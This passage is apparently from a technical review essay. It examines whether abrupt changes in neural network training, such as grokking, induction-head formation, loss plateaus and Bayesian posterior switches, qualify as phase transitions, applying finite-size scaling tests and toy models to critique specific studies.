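Ziyin and Ueda regard independence from model size as a strength of their theory. With one hidden layer, the transition occurs when the weight decay equals the strength of the correlation between inputs and targets, regardless of the number of weights. They also prove that the lowest loss cannot jump at any finite depth, including in ordinary nonlinear networks. They attribute the jumps seen in practice to training runs getting stuck in local minima.

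That last point limits how far the theorem applies to trained networks. The non-analytic point occurs in the best possible solution, and a run that starts from small weights may never reach that solution. A zero-temperature minimum also has no thermal fluctuations, so nothing can diverge near the boundary. By the strict definition, a finite network does have a phase transition here, but it lacks some of the features that make the concept useful in physics.

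### The limits theorists take

Zhao describes the usual pattern as non-uniform convergence. The curve for each finite size is smooth, and as size grows the curves approach a step, but more slowly at points closer to the threshold. Theories differ in which quantities they send to infinity (or zero), and what becomes sharp depends on the limit taken.

| Quantity taken to a limit | What stays fixed or in proportion | What becomes sharp |
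|---|---|---|
| Width, to infinity | Data | Final curvature as a function of the learning rate |
| Width and input dimension, to infinity | The ratio of the two; with finite data, also the ratio of examples to input dimension | Separation of one eigenvalue from the random bulk |
| Input dimension of a linear-attention model, to infinity | Context length and number of tasks grow in proportion; number of training sequences grows as the square | The change from memorizing tasks to inferring new ones from context |
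| Number of samples, to infinity | Network | Which region of weights the posterior favours |
| Training time, to infinity | Network and data | Boundaries between basins; the largest stable learning rate |
| Temperature, to zero | Network and data | The best solution as a function of weight decay |
| Depth, to infinity | Data | The lowest loss, which jumps at zero weight decay |

One model can have sharp boundaries from two of these limits. In the linear teacher-student model, a learning rate of 2 separates convergence from divergence at any network size, but only after infinite time. The eigenvalue boundary exists after a single update, but only for infinitely large matrices. In theory, this boundary is at a learning rate of 0.5 when the weight matrix is square and its initial scale is 1. An infinite random matrix has a hard edge, so an eigenvalue is either inside or outside it. In a finite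 matrix, the largest random eigenvalue varies between draws, so an eigenvalue that carries a weak signal can be hard to tell from it.

### How to test for a limit nobody can reach

Nobody can train an infinite network, so evidence for a true phase transition has to come from finite networks of several sizes. Physicists have the same problem when they simulate systems such as the magnet, and they handle it with finite-size scaling.

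Near Tc, the probability of magnetization m is proportional to exp(−N(r·m²/2 + m⁴/12)), with r = 1 − Tc/T. Substituting m = x/N^¼ turns the exponent into −(r√N·x²/2 + x⁴/12), where N appears only in the product r√N. Two magnets of different sizes therefore have the same distribution of x whenever r√N is the same for both. If we plot a suitably rescaled quantity against r√N, all sizes fall on one curve. Physicists call this data collapse.

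In 1981 Kurt Binder introduced a quantity that makes the test easier, because it needs no rescaling:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets mean an average over repeated measurements. This ratio depends only on the shape of the distribution. For a bell curve centred on zero, ⟨m⁴⟩ is exactly 3⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. For two tight, equal clusters at +m₀ and −m₀, U is 2/3. At Tc, r is zero for every size, so U has the same value, about 0.27, at every size.

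| Number of spins | U slightly above Tc (r = 0.1) | U at Tc | U slightly below Tc (r = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.15 | about 0.27 | about 0.45 |
| 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 0.27 | about 0.66 |

Plotted against temperature, the curves of U for different sizes cross at Tc and get steeper with increasing N. For spins that do not interact, U is 2/(3N) at every temperature, so the curves fall toward zero as N grows and never cross. Another check is the peak in the fluctuations, N times the variance of m, which grows as a power of N at a continuous transition and levels off at a crossover.

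These tests are routine in physics. *Data-enhanced self-learning projective quantum Monte Carlo with Rydberg-atom measurements* (2026) simulates atom arrays of several sizes and reports Binder curves that cross near one point, and a collapse that locates the transition at 1.151 ± 0.001. The crossing is only approximate because small systems deviate from the scaling law. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies the test to a network that stores patterns and recalls them from partial cues. Recall fails as the number of stored patterns rises, and the Binder curves for different numbers of neurons cross near the critical load. This case is close to the magnet because the neurons, like spins, are the interacting parts, and a larger system has more of them.

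It is less obvious what should count as size in an ordinary trained network. Pan and colleagues used the number of training examples. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and switched off random neurons during both training and testing. With 10% of neurons off in training, the loss curves for six training-set sizes cross where about 60% are off in testing. Below that rate more data lowers the loss, and above it more data raises it. They conjecture a transition resembling the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless type, where the distance over which parts of a system are correlated diverges faster than any power law.

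The crossing is weaker evidence than it looks. Pan and colleagues find that the loss varies as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent that depends on the share of neurons switched off. Curves of that form must cross where the exponent is zero, even if the exponent changes smoothly there. The infinite-data limit would still have a sharp boundary, for the same reason that (1 − η)^t has one at η = 2 as t goes to infinity. The claim about a particular type of transition rests on the scaling fits, which use training sets that span only a factor of six, from 10,000 to 60,000 examples.

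### Clock arithmetic at fifteen sizes and fifty seeds

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang, Wang and Calhoun apply the whole sequence of tests to grokking. Their size variable is p, the number of hours on the clock in clock arithmetic. Their control parameter is f, the fraction of the p² possible sums that the network trains on. They use only prime values of p, because other values contain smaller clocks, such as the even hours on a 12-hour clock. They rule out width, depth and parameter count as size variables, arguing that changing these changes the model, whereas finite-size scaling needs one family of systems that grows.

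Their order parameter describes the network's internal representation. They feed each trained network up to 7,600 unseen sums and record a vector of 128 numbers for each sum. They then split the variation among these vectors into 128 independent directions. The order parameter is the logarithm of the share of variation in the top five directions divided by the share in all the others. It would be about −3.2 if the variation were spread evenly, and about 4.6 if the top five directions held 99% of it. They reason that a network that has found the rule represents numbers with a few regular patterns, while one that has memorized does not. For each run they average the value over the last 1,000 steps or so.

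In every run, Bi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with a width of 128 for up to 40,000 steps, using a weight decay of 1. They started with a coarse sweep, then ran a denser one near the apparent boundary.

| | Coarse sweep | Dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Seeds per condition | 50 | 50 |
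| Where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage over a saturating curve | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Minimum of U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The order parameter rises with the training fraction, more steeply as p grows. The Binder curves cross near a common fraction, and the crossings show no significant drift with size. To test for a crossover, Bi and colleagues take the peak variance across seeds for each prime and fit it with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compare the fits using AIC, a score that combines misfit with the number of adjustable constants, where lower is better. Both curves have two constants, so the gap between their scores depends only on misfit. If each prime contributes one data point, a gap of 11.4 over 13 primes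 means the levelling curve has about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law, and a gap of 16.8 over six primes means it has about 16 times.

The two sweeps disagree on the order of the transition. The coarse sweep suggests a continuous transition, since the minimum of U extrapolates to about zero. In the dense sweep, the minimum is negative for the two largest primes, which physicists often see at first-order transitions. Two clusters of runs can make U negative. For example, if four-fifths of the runs had an order parameter of 0 and the rest had a value of 1, U would be −2/3. But Bi and colleagues found a single cluster of seeds at every setting they examined, with no sign of coexistence, and they leave the order unresolved. A single cluster can also give a negative U. An exponential distribution has one peak and a long tail, and its U is −1, so a few unusual seeds could be responsible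 for the negative minima.

### How much the clock result can bear

The first problem is that increasing p gives the same network more numbers to tell apart and more examples, whereas N in the magnet counts the interacting parts. With a training fraction of 0.4, the network sees about 1,100 training sums when p is 53 and about 63,000 when p is 397. A budget of 40,000 steps with 512 examples each allows about 18,000 passes over the data in the first case and about 325 in the second. Bi and colleagues stop a run early only after it has grokked and settled, so every failed run has had the full budget. Even so, the boundary might partly reflect which networks had enough time to generalize.

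The fixed width is a second difficulty, which Bi and colleagues acknowledge. As p grows far beyond 397, a network of width 128 must eventually run short of capacity, so the limit of infinite p would describe a network that cannot do the task. A limit in which width grows with p would make more sense, but it requires changing the model, and they chose to vary p to avoid that. They claim to provide finite-size diagnostics for one family of tasks, and explicitly do not claim a theorem about an infinite system.

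Their fluctuations also differ from a magnet's. In a magnet the fluctuations are thermal, and the variance is multiplied by the system size N. Bi and colleagues measure the variance across random seeds, using the same training sums for every seed, and multiply it by the number of seeds. That number is always 50, so the growth they report is growth in the raw variance. In the magnet at Tc, the raw variance shrinks as 1/√N, and the product grows only because of the factor N. In the networks, the raw variance can grow even if the boundary gets no sharper. The order parameter is a logarithm with no upper bound, so if the distance between its memorizing and generalizing values widens with p, the seeds near the boundary will spread out more.

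The Binder test has a related weakness, since its curves can cross without a critical point. An ordinary order parameter averages to zero in the disordered phase, so U runs from 0 there to 2/3 in the ordered phase. The order parameter here is mostly positive, so U is near 2/3 in either phase when the seeds agree closely on a positive value, and it dips where they disagree. Curves for two sizes can then cross on the sides of their dips if the dips differ in depth and width. Bi and colleagues list all the pairwise crossings and keep the dominant group. They argue correctly that a moment ratio can still become size-independent at a transition without the magnet's symmetry, but a crossing is weaker evidence of a transition when the curves have this shape.

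The levelling curve is only one of many possible crossovers. A magnet held at 1.01Tc has finite fluctuations in the infinite limit, but they keep growing with size until it has something like 10,000 spins. Someone who could simulate only smaller magnets would wrongly favour the power law. Bi and colleagues used primes that span less than a factor of eight, and they describe their comparison as a test against a simple alternative. Their attempt at data collapse failed, with estimates of the exponent that sets how quickly the transition sharpens ranging from 0.5 to 3.0.

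Some checks supported the result. Subtraction and multiplication also produced crossings and favoured the power law, with AIC gaps of 9.2 and 8.7. Using the top three directions instead of the top five gave the same result, though using ten weakened it. There is good evidence for a boundary that sharpens with p over this range, but much weaker evidence that it would become singular in some limit, partly because nobody has specified the limit.

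### Grokking as slow relaxation

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes a rival account of grokking, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, that involves no phase transition. They compare a grokking network to a liquid that cools too fast to crystallize and turns into glass. The molecules move ever more slowly and continue toward equilibrium for a very long time, without crossing a sharp boundary. On this account, generalizing solutions occupy a much larger volume of weight space than memorizing ones, so they are statistically favoured from the start. The network fits its data quickly, reaches the less numerous memorizing solutions first, and then takes a long time to leave them. The training loss falls steadily, and the number of accessible states does not collapse between memorization and generalization.

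According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, this analysis establishes where the network should end up but doesn't describe the motion directly. It attributes the delay to weak gradients once the loss is low. *How to explain grokking* (2024) describes the motion more concretely. The weights that fit the training data perfectly include narrow ravines and wide valleys. Noise in training makes the network wander at random along a ravine until it finds a wide valley, where the solutions that generalize are. The time this wandering takes is proportional to the square of the distance covered. If memorizing and grokking involve paths of similar length, grokking should take about the square of the time memorizing takes, which the paper compares with simulated times of about 10³ and 10⁶ steps. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the path lengths are similar.

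Bi and colleagues reply that shared crossings, growing fluctuations and a boundary that sharpens with p fit a transition better than generic slowness. This is reasonable, but the two accounts are partly about different things. The glass account concerns how long training takes for one network at given settings, while the finite-size tests concern where networks end up as the settings change. Both could be right, for example if the transition is first-order, with generalization becoming the favoured state at some amount of data while the old state persists. They do predict different effects of longer training. If slowness alone produces the boundary at a training fraction of about 0.4, training ten times longer should move it to a lower fraction, whereas a boundary between equilibrium phases would not move.

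### Phases without a limit

Many researchers use "phase transition" without appealing to an infinite limit. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) defines phases by the complexity of a network's internal representations and proposes that a "complexity phase transition" is the central mechanism of grokking. It justifies the term by arguing that the memorizing and generalizing phases are clearly distinct, and that mathematical bounds on the error on new examples link complexity to generalization. A finite network can have phases in this operational sense, because a measurement sorts its states into two groups and training takes it from one to the other. If the measurement also helps predict which networks will generalize, the classification is useful whether or not any quantity diverges in an infinite limit.

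The operational sense is easier to satisfy but supports fewer conclusions. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They tracked the length of the words it produced, how many were correct and incorrect, and the variety of its vocabulary. Several of these statistics changed together at one point in training, while the ordinary loss curves showed nothing unusual. They treat the coherence of words as an order parameter. The model plausibly reorganized at that point, from producing fragments to producing words. But the evidence comes from a model of one size, so it can't show whether the change would sharpen in larger ones, and "phase transition" means no more here than "abrupt change".

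## Abrupt changes during a training run

In their Shakespeare experiment, Hong and Hong treat the training epoch, one pass through the training data, as the control variable and compare it to temperature. Time is plotted on the horizontal axis, where temperature would go, but it works differently from temperature. A very simple equation can produce a sudden jump in time without any phase transition.

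### Why training time is not like temperature

A physicist measuring a magnet at 0.9Tc sets the temperature, waits for the magnet to settle, and takes a reading. Apart from metastable states near a first-order transition, the reading depends only on the temperature, so warming the magnet and cooling it again gives the same value. A network can't be held at step 5,000 until it settles, because freezing the weights stops all change and further training moves it to step 5,001. Each state develops from the last, so two runs with identical settings but different starting weights can be far apart at the same step. An experimenter also can't sweep training time backward to look for hysteresis.

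Lavie and colleagues list the amount of training data, the sequence length, the vocabulary size and the noise as quantities that affect their phase boundaries. They don't list training steps, because their theory describes only where training ends up. A settled phase would last as long as the settings stayed fixed, but the state after a jump during training may not. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work in which in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve later predictions, appeared during training and then faded as training continued.

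Training time can act as a control parameter if some quantity changes slowly enough for the rest of the network to adjust to it. That quantity could be a falling learning rate, or the overall size of the weights as weight decay shrinks them. Zhao describes an abrupt learning event using an effective landscape with two minima, which training changes until the structured solution dominates the memorizing one. If the data and weight decay are fixed, the loss remains the same function of the weights throughout training, so the effective landscape can change only through a slow variable. That variable would be the control parameter, and a plot against it would be more informative than a plot against training steps.

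### A smooth rule that gives a plateau and a drop

Consider the two-layer chain again, with one weight in each layer, a target output of 1 and no weight decay. If both weights equal w, gradient descent changes each at the rate w(1 − w²). The output, u = w², then follows

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

where time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. When u is near 0, it grows slowly, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. When u is near 1, it grows slowly because little error remains. In between it rises quickly. From a starting value u₀, the solution is u(t) = 1/(1 + (1/u₀ − 1)e^(−2t)).

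| Starting output u₀ | Time to reach 50% | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.5 | 2.2 | 64% |
| 10⁻¹² | 13.8 | 2.2 | 16% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 115 | 2.2 | 2% |

A smaller starting value u₀ shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. At time 5, the run that started at 10⁻³ has an output of 0.96, while the run that started at 10⁻¹² is still at about 0.00000002, so time 5 is not a general boundary for this network. The curve becomes a true step only if we divide time by the time to 50% and then let u₀ go to zero. In that limit, the output is 0 before rescaled time 1 and 1 after it. The rise still takes as many training steps as before, but the wait before it gets longer.

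The point w = 0 is a saddle. The loss is flat there, but it falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Training has no barrier to cross, and if the starting output is a billion times smaller, the wait is only four times as long. So a long plateau is not evidence that the network is stuck in a valley.

Larger linear networks can have several plateaus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces this explanation to Saxe and colleagues, who showed that such networks learn different patterns in the data at different rates. For a pattern of strength s, the rule becomes du/dt = 2u(s − u). If both start at 10⁻¹², a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 13.8 and one of strength 0.5 at time 26.9, so the loss falls in steps. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that noise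 helps networks leave saddles efficiently, but that most of the training time can still be spent near them. It is less clear how far the theory applies to language models. Gopalani and Hu (2025) point out in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that the results for transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models, need strong assumptions, such as starting weights close to zero.

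### Induction heads

The best-known jump during language model training is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Given the text A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier B, looks at what followed it, and predicts C. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, these heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which isolates the benefit of the extra context. This score changed abruptly in the same window, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

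The researchers also made induction heads easier to form. These heads normally need an earlier layer to mark each position with the token before it. When the researchers built this marking into the attention computation, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and the jump came earlier in deeper models. This is stronger evidence than removing a head from a finished model, which shows only that the model depends on the head at that point.

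The reason for the abrupt change is less obvious. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the mechanism into five computations. A first-layer head has to attend to the previous token and copy it to the current position. A second-layer head has to read the right parts of the hidden state, match the current token with the copied labels, and send the token it finds to the output. The paper groups these into three subcircuits and attributes the abrupt change to their interaction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* instead concludes from the same work that many heads gradually develop induction-like behaviour, that their contributions largely add up, and that the sharp jump comes from the total.

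Addition can't fully explain the sharpness, because an average of gradual curves is never steeper than its steepest component. The sharpness could come from turning scores into probabilities. Suppose the heads steadily raise the score of the correct token from 0 to 20 above all the others, in a vocabulary of 50,000. The token's probability stays below 10% until its lead reaches 8.6, then passes 90% at 13.0. Accuracy would appear to jump, but the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, would fall almost in a straight line from the start. A plateau and drop in the loss itself more likely comes from parts that are useless without each other, like the two weights in the chain.

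*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives a similar account, using a model simple enough that its loss can be plotted against two main quantities, the strength of attention to the previous token in one layer and the strength of matching in the next. The loss is flat when both strengths are near zero, drops sharply when both are around 1, and then flattens again, which matches the two plateaus in the training curve. Nothing outside the network changes during training. The plot assumes that the remaining weights adjust almost immediately to their best values, which is a strong simplification.

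### Progress hidden under a flat loss

Gopalani and Hu studied loss plateaus in a setting where memorization plays no part. Their main network, a transformer with one layer and one attention head, received 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every training step used 256 newly drawn sequences, so training loss and loss on new data were practically the same. The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

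For each output, the network needs to attend only to the one or two numbers involved. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on those positions rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8. The rise was already well under way between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. During this plateau the network got the first output right, which only requires copying. Its other outputs mostly repeated one token, and its hidden vectors at different positions pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction).

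They then multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant from the start of training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, while factors of 0.2 and 0.5 lengthened it. When they gave the network its final embeddings and attention weights and retrained everything else, it learned much faster and without a significant plateau. Giving it the final versions of other components did not have this effect. So slow learning of attention is a cause of the plateau in this task, although they leave open why attention is slow to learn.

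Zhao recommends four steps for analysing an abrupt learning event: identify the visible event, track hidden variables, build a reduced model of how those variables change, and test the model by intervention. Gopalani and Hu did all of these except build a reduced model. Their evidence from real language models is more limited. In four Pythia models, the similarity between hidden vectors started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements confirm that the vectors collapse early in training, but they don't test whether slow attention learning causes an abrupt drop in those models.

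### Grokking as a time course

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that small networks that had grokked clock addition used trigonometric identities to add. The researchers used this finding to build progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. Applied to earlier checkpoints, the measures rose gradually throughout the plateau. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, test accuracy jumped when the general mechanism was complete and the network had removed the memorizing parts. The method is limited as a warning system because researchers usually need to understand the finished mechanism before they can measure its progress.

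Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tried to avoid this by tracking two general quantities across groups of neurons. Synergy is information that neurons carry only in combination, and redundancy is information that several of them share. In a network with 250 hidden neurons, synergy peaked early in the runs that later grokked, while runs with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not grok. They identified five phases of training with a weight decay of 0.1, but at 2.0 two of these disappeared and a new one followed convergence, so the phases are specific to particular runs. In the title, "phase transition" refers to a change over epochs in a network of one size. Clauw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

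The most detailed recent account separates the moment when a change becomes possible from the moment when it happens. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attached a probe to a one-layer transformer learning clock addition. The probe tries to sort the network's hidden vectors into ten clusters and has no effect on training. At first all ten cluster centres can sit together at the mean of the vectors. A number β, the inverse of the clusters' variance, sets how tight the clusters are. The centres become unstable there and start to separate when β exceeds

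βc = 1/(largest variance of the hidden vectors in any direction)

If the largest variance is 4, for example, the threshold is 0.25. With a 97-hour clock, 30% of the sums used for training and a weight decay of 1.0, β crossed the threshold at about step 37. The network had memorized its training sums by about step 250, but test accuracy didn't pass 50%, which Yang calls escape, until about step 8,900. Changing the weight decay had little effect on when β crossed the threshold but a large effect on when escape happened.

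| Weight decay | Mean escape step, three seeds | Escape step × weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | about 11,600 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | about 11,200 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | about 11,400 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | about 17,600 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | about 14,700 |
| 0 | none within 50,000 steps | |

Yang fits the escape time as proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23. Consistent with this fit, the product in the last column changes only about twofold when weight decay changes tenfold. The optimizer shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction proportional to weight decay, so accumulated shrinkage predicts the escape much better than the number of steps does. This supports the view that something has to decay before the network can generalize. Raising the share of data used for training from 30% to 50% also made the escape earlier, at about step 1,250.

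The other half of Yang's account, that the network spends the plateau on a saddle that became unstable at step 37, is harder to accept. The instability is in the probe's cluster centres, which doesn't imply that the network is near a saddle of its own loss. β also rose above βc in all 15 runs of the main comparison, including the ones that never generalized. With no weight decay, β/βc ended up higher than in any run that grokked, although the equation Yang uses predicts faster escape the further β is above βc. The crossing may be necessary for grokking, but predicting whether and when a network will grok depends mostly on knowing the weight decay. The claim that zero weight decay prevents escape altogether needs a longer run to support it, because at 50,000 steps the runs with weight decays of 0.1 and 0.2 would also have looked as if they would never escape.

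### How plotting changes the jump

A quantity that decays exponentially, e^(−t/τ), falls fastest at the start and has no plateau. But on a logarithmic time axis from 0.001τ to 10τ, it is nearly flat across the left half of the plot and then drops. A log axis also compresses late changes. In a plot that ends at step 100,000, a rise between steps 50,000 and 100,000 fills half the width on a linear axis, but only 6% on a log axis that starts at step 1. A linear axis can hide small but real gains, as Viering and Loog note for curves over training set size. But because a log axis can make exponential decay look sudden, a change should be called sudden only if it looks sudden on a linear axis.

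Yang's second experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a language model's hidden vectors into many simple features. Yang scored each feature by how consistently it responded to one part of speech, then measured how well early scores predicted final ones. The rank correlation between them was 0.06 at step 178, 0.16 at step 261, 0.31 at step 464, 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. Yang calls this a sharp dynamical phase transition. The correlation does start near zero and rise early in the 20,000-step run, but by these numbers the rise is spread between steps 178 and 10,000, a roughly 56-fold increase in training time.

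Sparse checkpoints make a change look more sudden than it is. In the chain that starts at 10⁻¹², measurements every 5 units of time give 0.0005 at time 10 and 0.91 at time 15. Measurements every 0.5 units would put about four points on the rise. The OLMo-2 result above has a related problem, because the collapse had already happened by the earliest available checkpoint, at step 150.

Smoothing has the opposite effect. Averaging the chain's output over a window of 5 time units stretches its rise from 2.2 to about 4.5 units. Averaging across seeds can stretch a jump much further. In Yang's runs with a weight decay of 0.1, the escape step varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 24,000, although the internal change took only a few hundred steps in the standard run. An average over seeds like these would show a staircase or a slope that no single network followed. A language model's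 total loss also averages over many kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns separate skills abruptly at different times.

A simpler possible explanation for an abrupt change is that the network takes larger steps at some point, which would fit ordinary learning into a short time. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested this in a language model trained to fill in missing words, whose loss drops suddenly as it acquires attention patterns that follow grammar. The drop was still abrupt when the loss was plotted against the size of the weights, their distance from where they started, or the total length of the path they had travelled.

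The chain would fail this check. When its loss is plotted against the distance its weights have moved, the fall from 90% to 10% of the starting loss is spread over about 60% of the path. The weights hardly move during the plateau. The grammar result therefore suggests that more than a slow start from a saddle was involved. Path length is the weakest of the three axes, because it is nearly the same as counting steps when the optimizer's steps are similar in length. None of the three axes is a control parameter, since they all record the progress of one run.

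### Order parameters plotted against time

Hong and Hong use a linear axis and five seeds, which removes some of these concerns. They had each trained network generate text, cut the text into windows of 21 words, and counted the correct words in each window, meaning those that appear in the vocabulary of the training text. Their main order parameter is the dispersion of these counts (the variance divided by the mean), which is 1 for a Poisson distribution, where events occur at random at a constant average rate. During training, the dispersion for correct words fell from near 1 to well below 1, and the dispersion for incorrect words did the reverse. They interpret this as a reorganization at epochs 230 to 250.

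Most of this flip would happen even if nothing became more organized. When each of 21 words is correct independently with probability p, the dispersion is exactly 1 − p for the correct count and p for the incorrect count. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.9, dispersion falls from 0.95 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.9 for incorrect words. Dispersion then mostly reflects the share of correct words. The second statistic compares the same counts with a Poisson distribution, so it is not independent evidence. This argument does not explain why the dispersion of correct words briefly returned toward 1 during the change, or why the average length of correct words rose in an S-shape from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

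Hong and Hong also argue that the change resembles a first-order transition. The number of distinct wrong words peaks near epoch 250 before it collapses, and they take this temporary worsening as a sign that the network crossed a barrier. But a statistic can peak in the middle of a smooth change. In the chain, the loss falls throughout, while u(1 − u) rises from nearly 0 to 0.25 at the halfway point and then returns to 0. Crossing a barrier would raise the loss, and they describe their loss curves as smooth.

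*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) claims a continuous transition early in training, based on how strongly neurons are connected. The susceptibility, which corresponds to the fluctuations in a magnet, peaks at the change, and the paper states that it diverges. The change comes earlier with a larger learning rate, as it would for any process that depends on steps multiplied by learning rate. Fluctuations can also peak without a transition. If half of a set of chains start at 10⁻³ and half at 10⁻⁴, the standard deviation of their outputs rises from almost 0 to about 0.26 at time 4 and then vanishes, only because some runs are ahead of others. In the paper's results, the transition also gradually fades as the models grow, which weakens the claim further because a true phase transition should get sharper.

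## Transitions in the posterior and jumps in training

The number of training examples, unlike the training step, can act as a control parameter. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, developed for Bayesian statistics, describes how the posterior over a network's weights can move abruptly from one kind of solution to another as that number grows. Some researchers suspect that sudden drops in a training curve reflect the same transitions, although the theory does not directly describe gradient descent.

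### Loss against volume

The posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to the integral over that region of the prior times exp(−nLₙ), where n is the number of examples and Lₙ is the average loss per example. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the data. Weights whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. So the integral is roughly exp(−nL), where L is the lowest loss in the region, times the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of L.

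If the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², these weights form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. For a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼.

Directions in which the loss doesn't change at all add nothing to λ. In the two-layer chain with a target of 1 and no weight decay, the perfect solutions are the pairs of weights whose product is 1. These pairs form a curve, and only movement off the curve raises the loss, so λ is ½ although the chain has two weights. When the data determine each of the d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ because many settings of their weights compute the same function. Statisticians call such models singular. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed λ as a measure of a network's complexity in *The Local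 Learning Coefficient*.

Setting ε to 1/n makes the volume proportional to n^−λ. Taking minus the logarithm of the whole integral gives the region's local free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n + constant

A region with lower F has more posterior probability. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as its logarithm. With few examples, a crude solution that many weight settings can produce may therefore have the lower F, while with enough examples the more accurate solution always does. If A is the simple solution and B the accurate one, and we ignore the constants, their free energies are equal at the critical sample size n*, where

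n*/ln n* = (λ_B − λ_A)/(L_A − L_B)

The jump of the posterior from A to B around n* is a Bayesian transition.

### Five arrows or six

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked this out in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* for a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six input numbers into two, then approximates all six from those two. Only one input is nonzero at a time, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has 18 weights. Twelve of them form six arrows in a plane, one for each input, and the other six are biases, which are constants added to the outputs.

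In the relevant solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The 6-gon represents every input. The 5-gon ignores one input, and this omission causes about four-fifths of its loss. Rotating the 6-gon doesn't change its loss, so only 17 of the 18 directions affect the loss, and λ is half that number, 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This leaves 14 directions that affect the loss, so λ is 7.

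The losses are 0.06874 for the 5-gon and 0.04819 for the 6-gon, a difference of 0.02055. So n*/ln n* is 1.5/0.02055, or about 73, which gives a critical size of about 445. Chen and colleagues report 601 because they include an estimate of the constants. Since the 6-gon needs longer arrows and their prior favours small weights, the constants add about 2.75 to the 6-gon's free energy relative to the 5-gon's.

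Both figures leave out a factor of one half. The paper defines the probability of an output as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the loss in the free energy should be half the squared error. The published losses are full squared errors. On their scale, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of ⅓, the average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Halving the losses in the free energy roughly doubles the critical size.

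| Loss used in the formula | Critical size without constants | With the paper's constants |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | about 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | about 1,010 | about 1,320 |

To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior at a range of data sizes, with ten datasets at each size, and classified each sample by the shape of its arrows. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. That fits the published prediction of 601, but according to the paper the sampler used the likelihood that includes the factor of one half, and with that factor the same formula predicts about 1,320. The code may have omitted the half, or the estimated constants may be wrong, since they leave out how steeply the loss rises around each solution. If the difference between the constants were about −3 instead of +2.75, the corrected prediction would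 fall to 650. The sampling is good evidence that the switch happens, but the close numerical agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks.

The switch is also gradual. With the paper's constants and full squared errors, the 6-gon's share of the two shapes' combined probability rises from 3% at 400 examples to 14% at 500, 50% at 600, 86% at 700 and 97% at 800. Over this range, the posterior is a mixture of two separate clusters, as at a first-order transition in a small system. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) classifies such switches as first-order.

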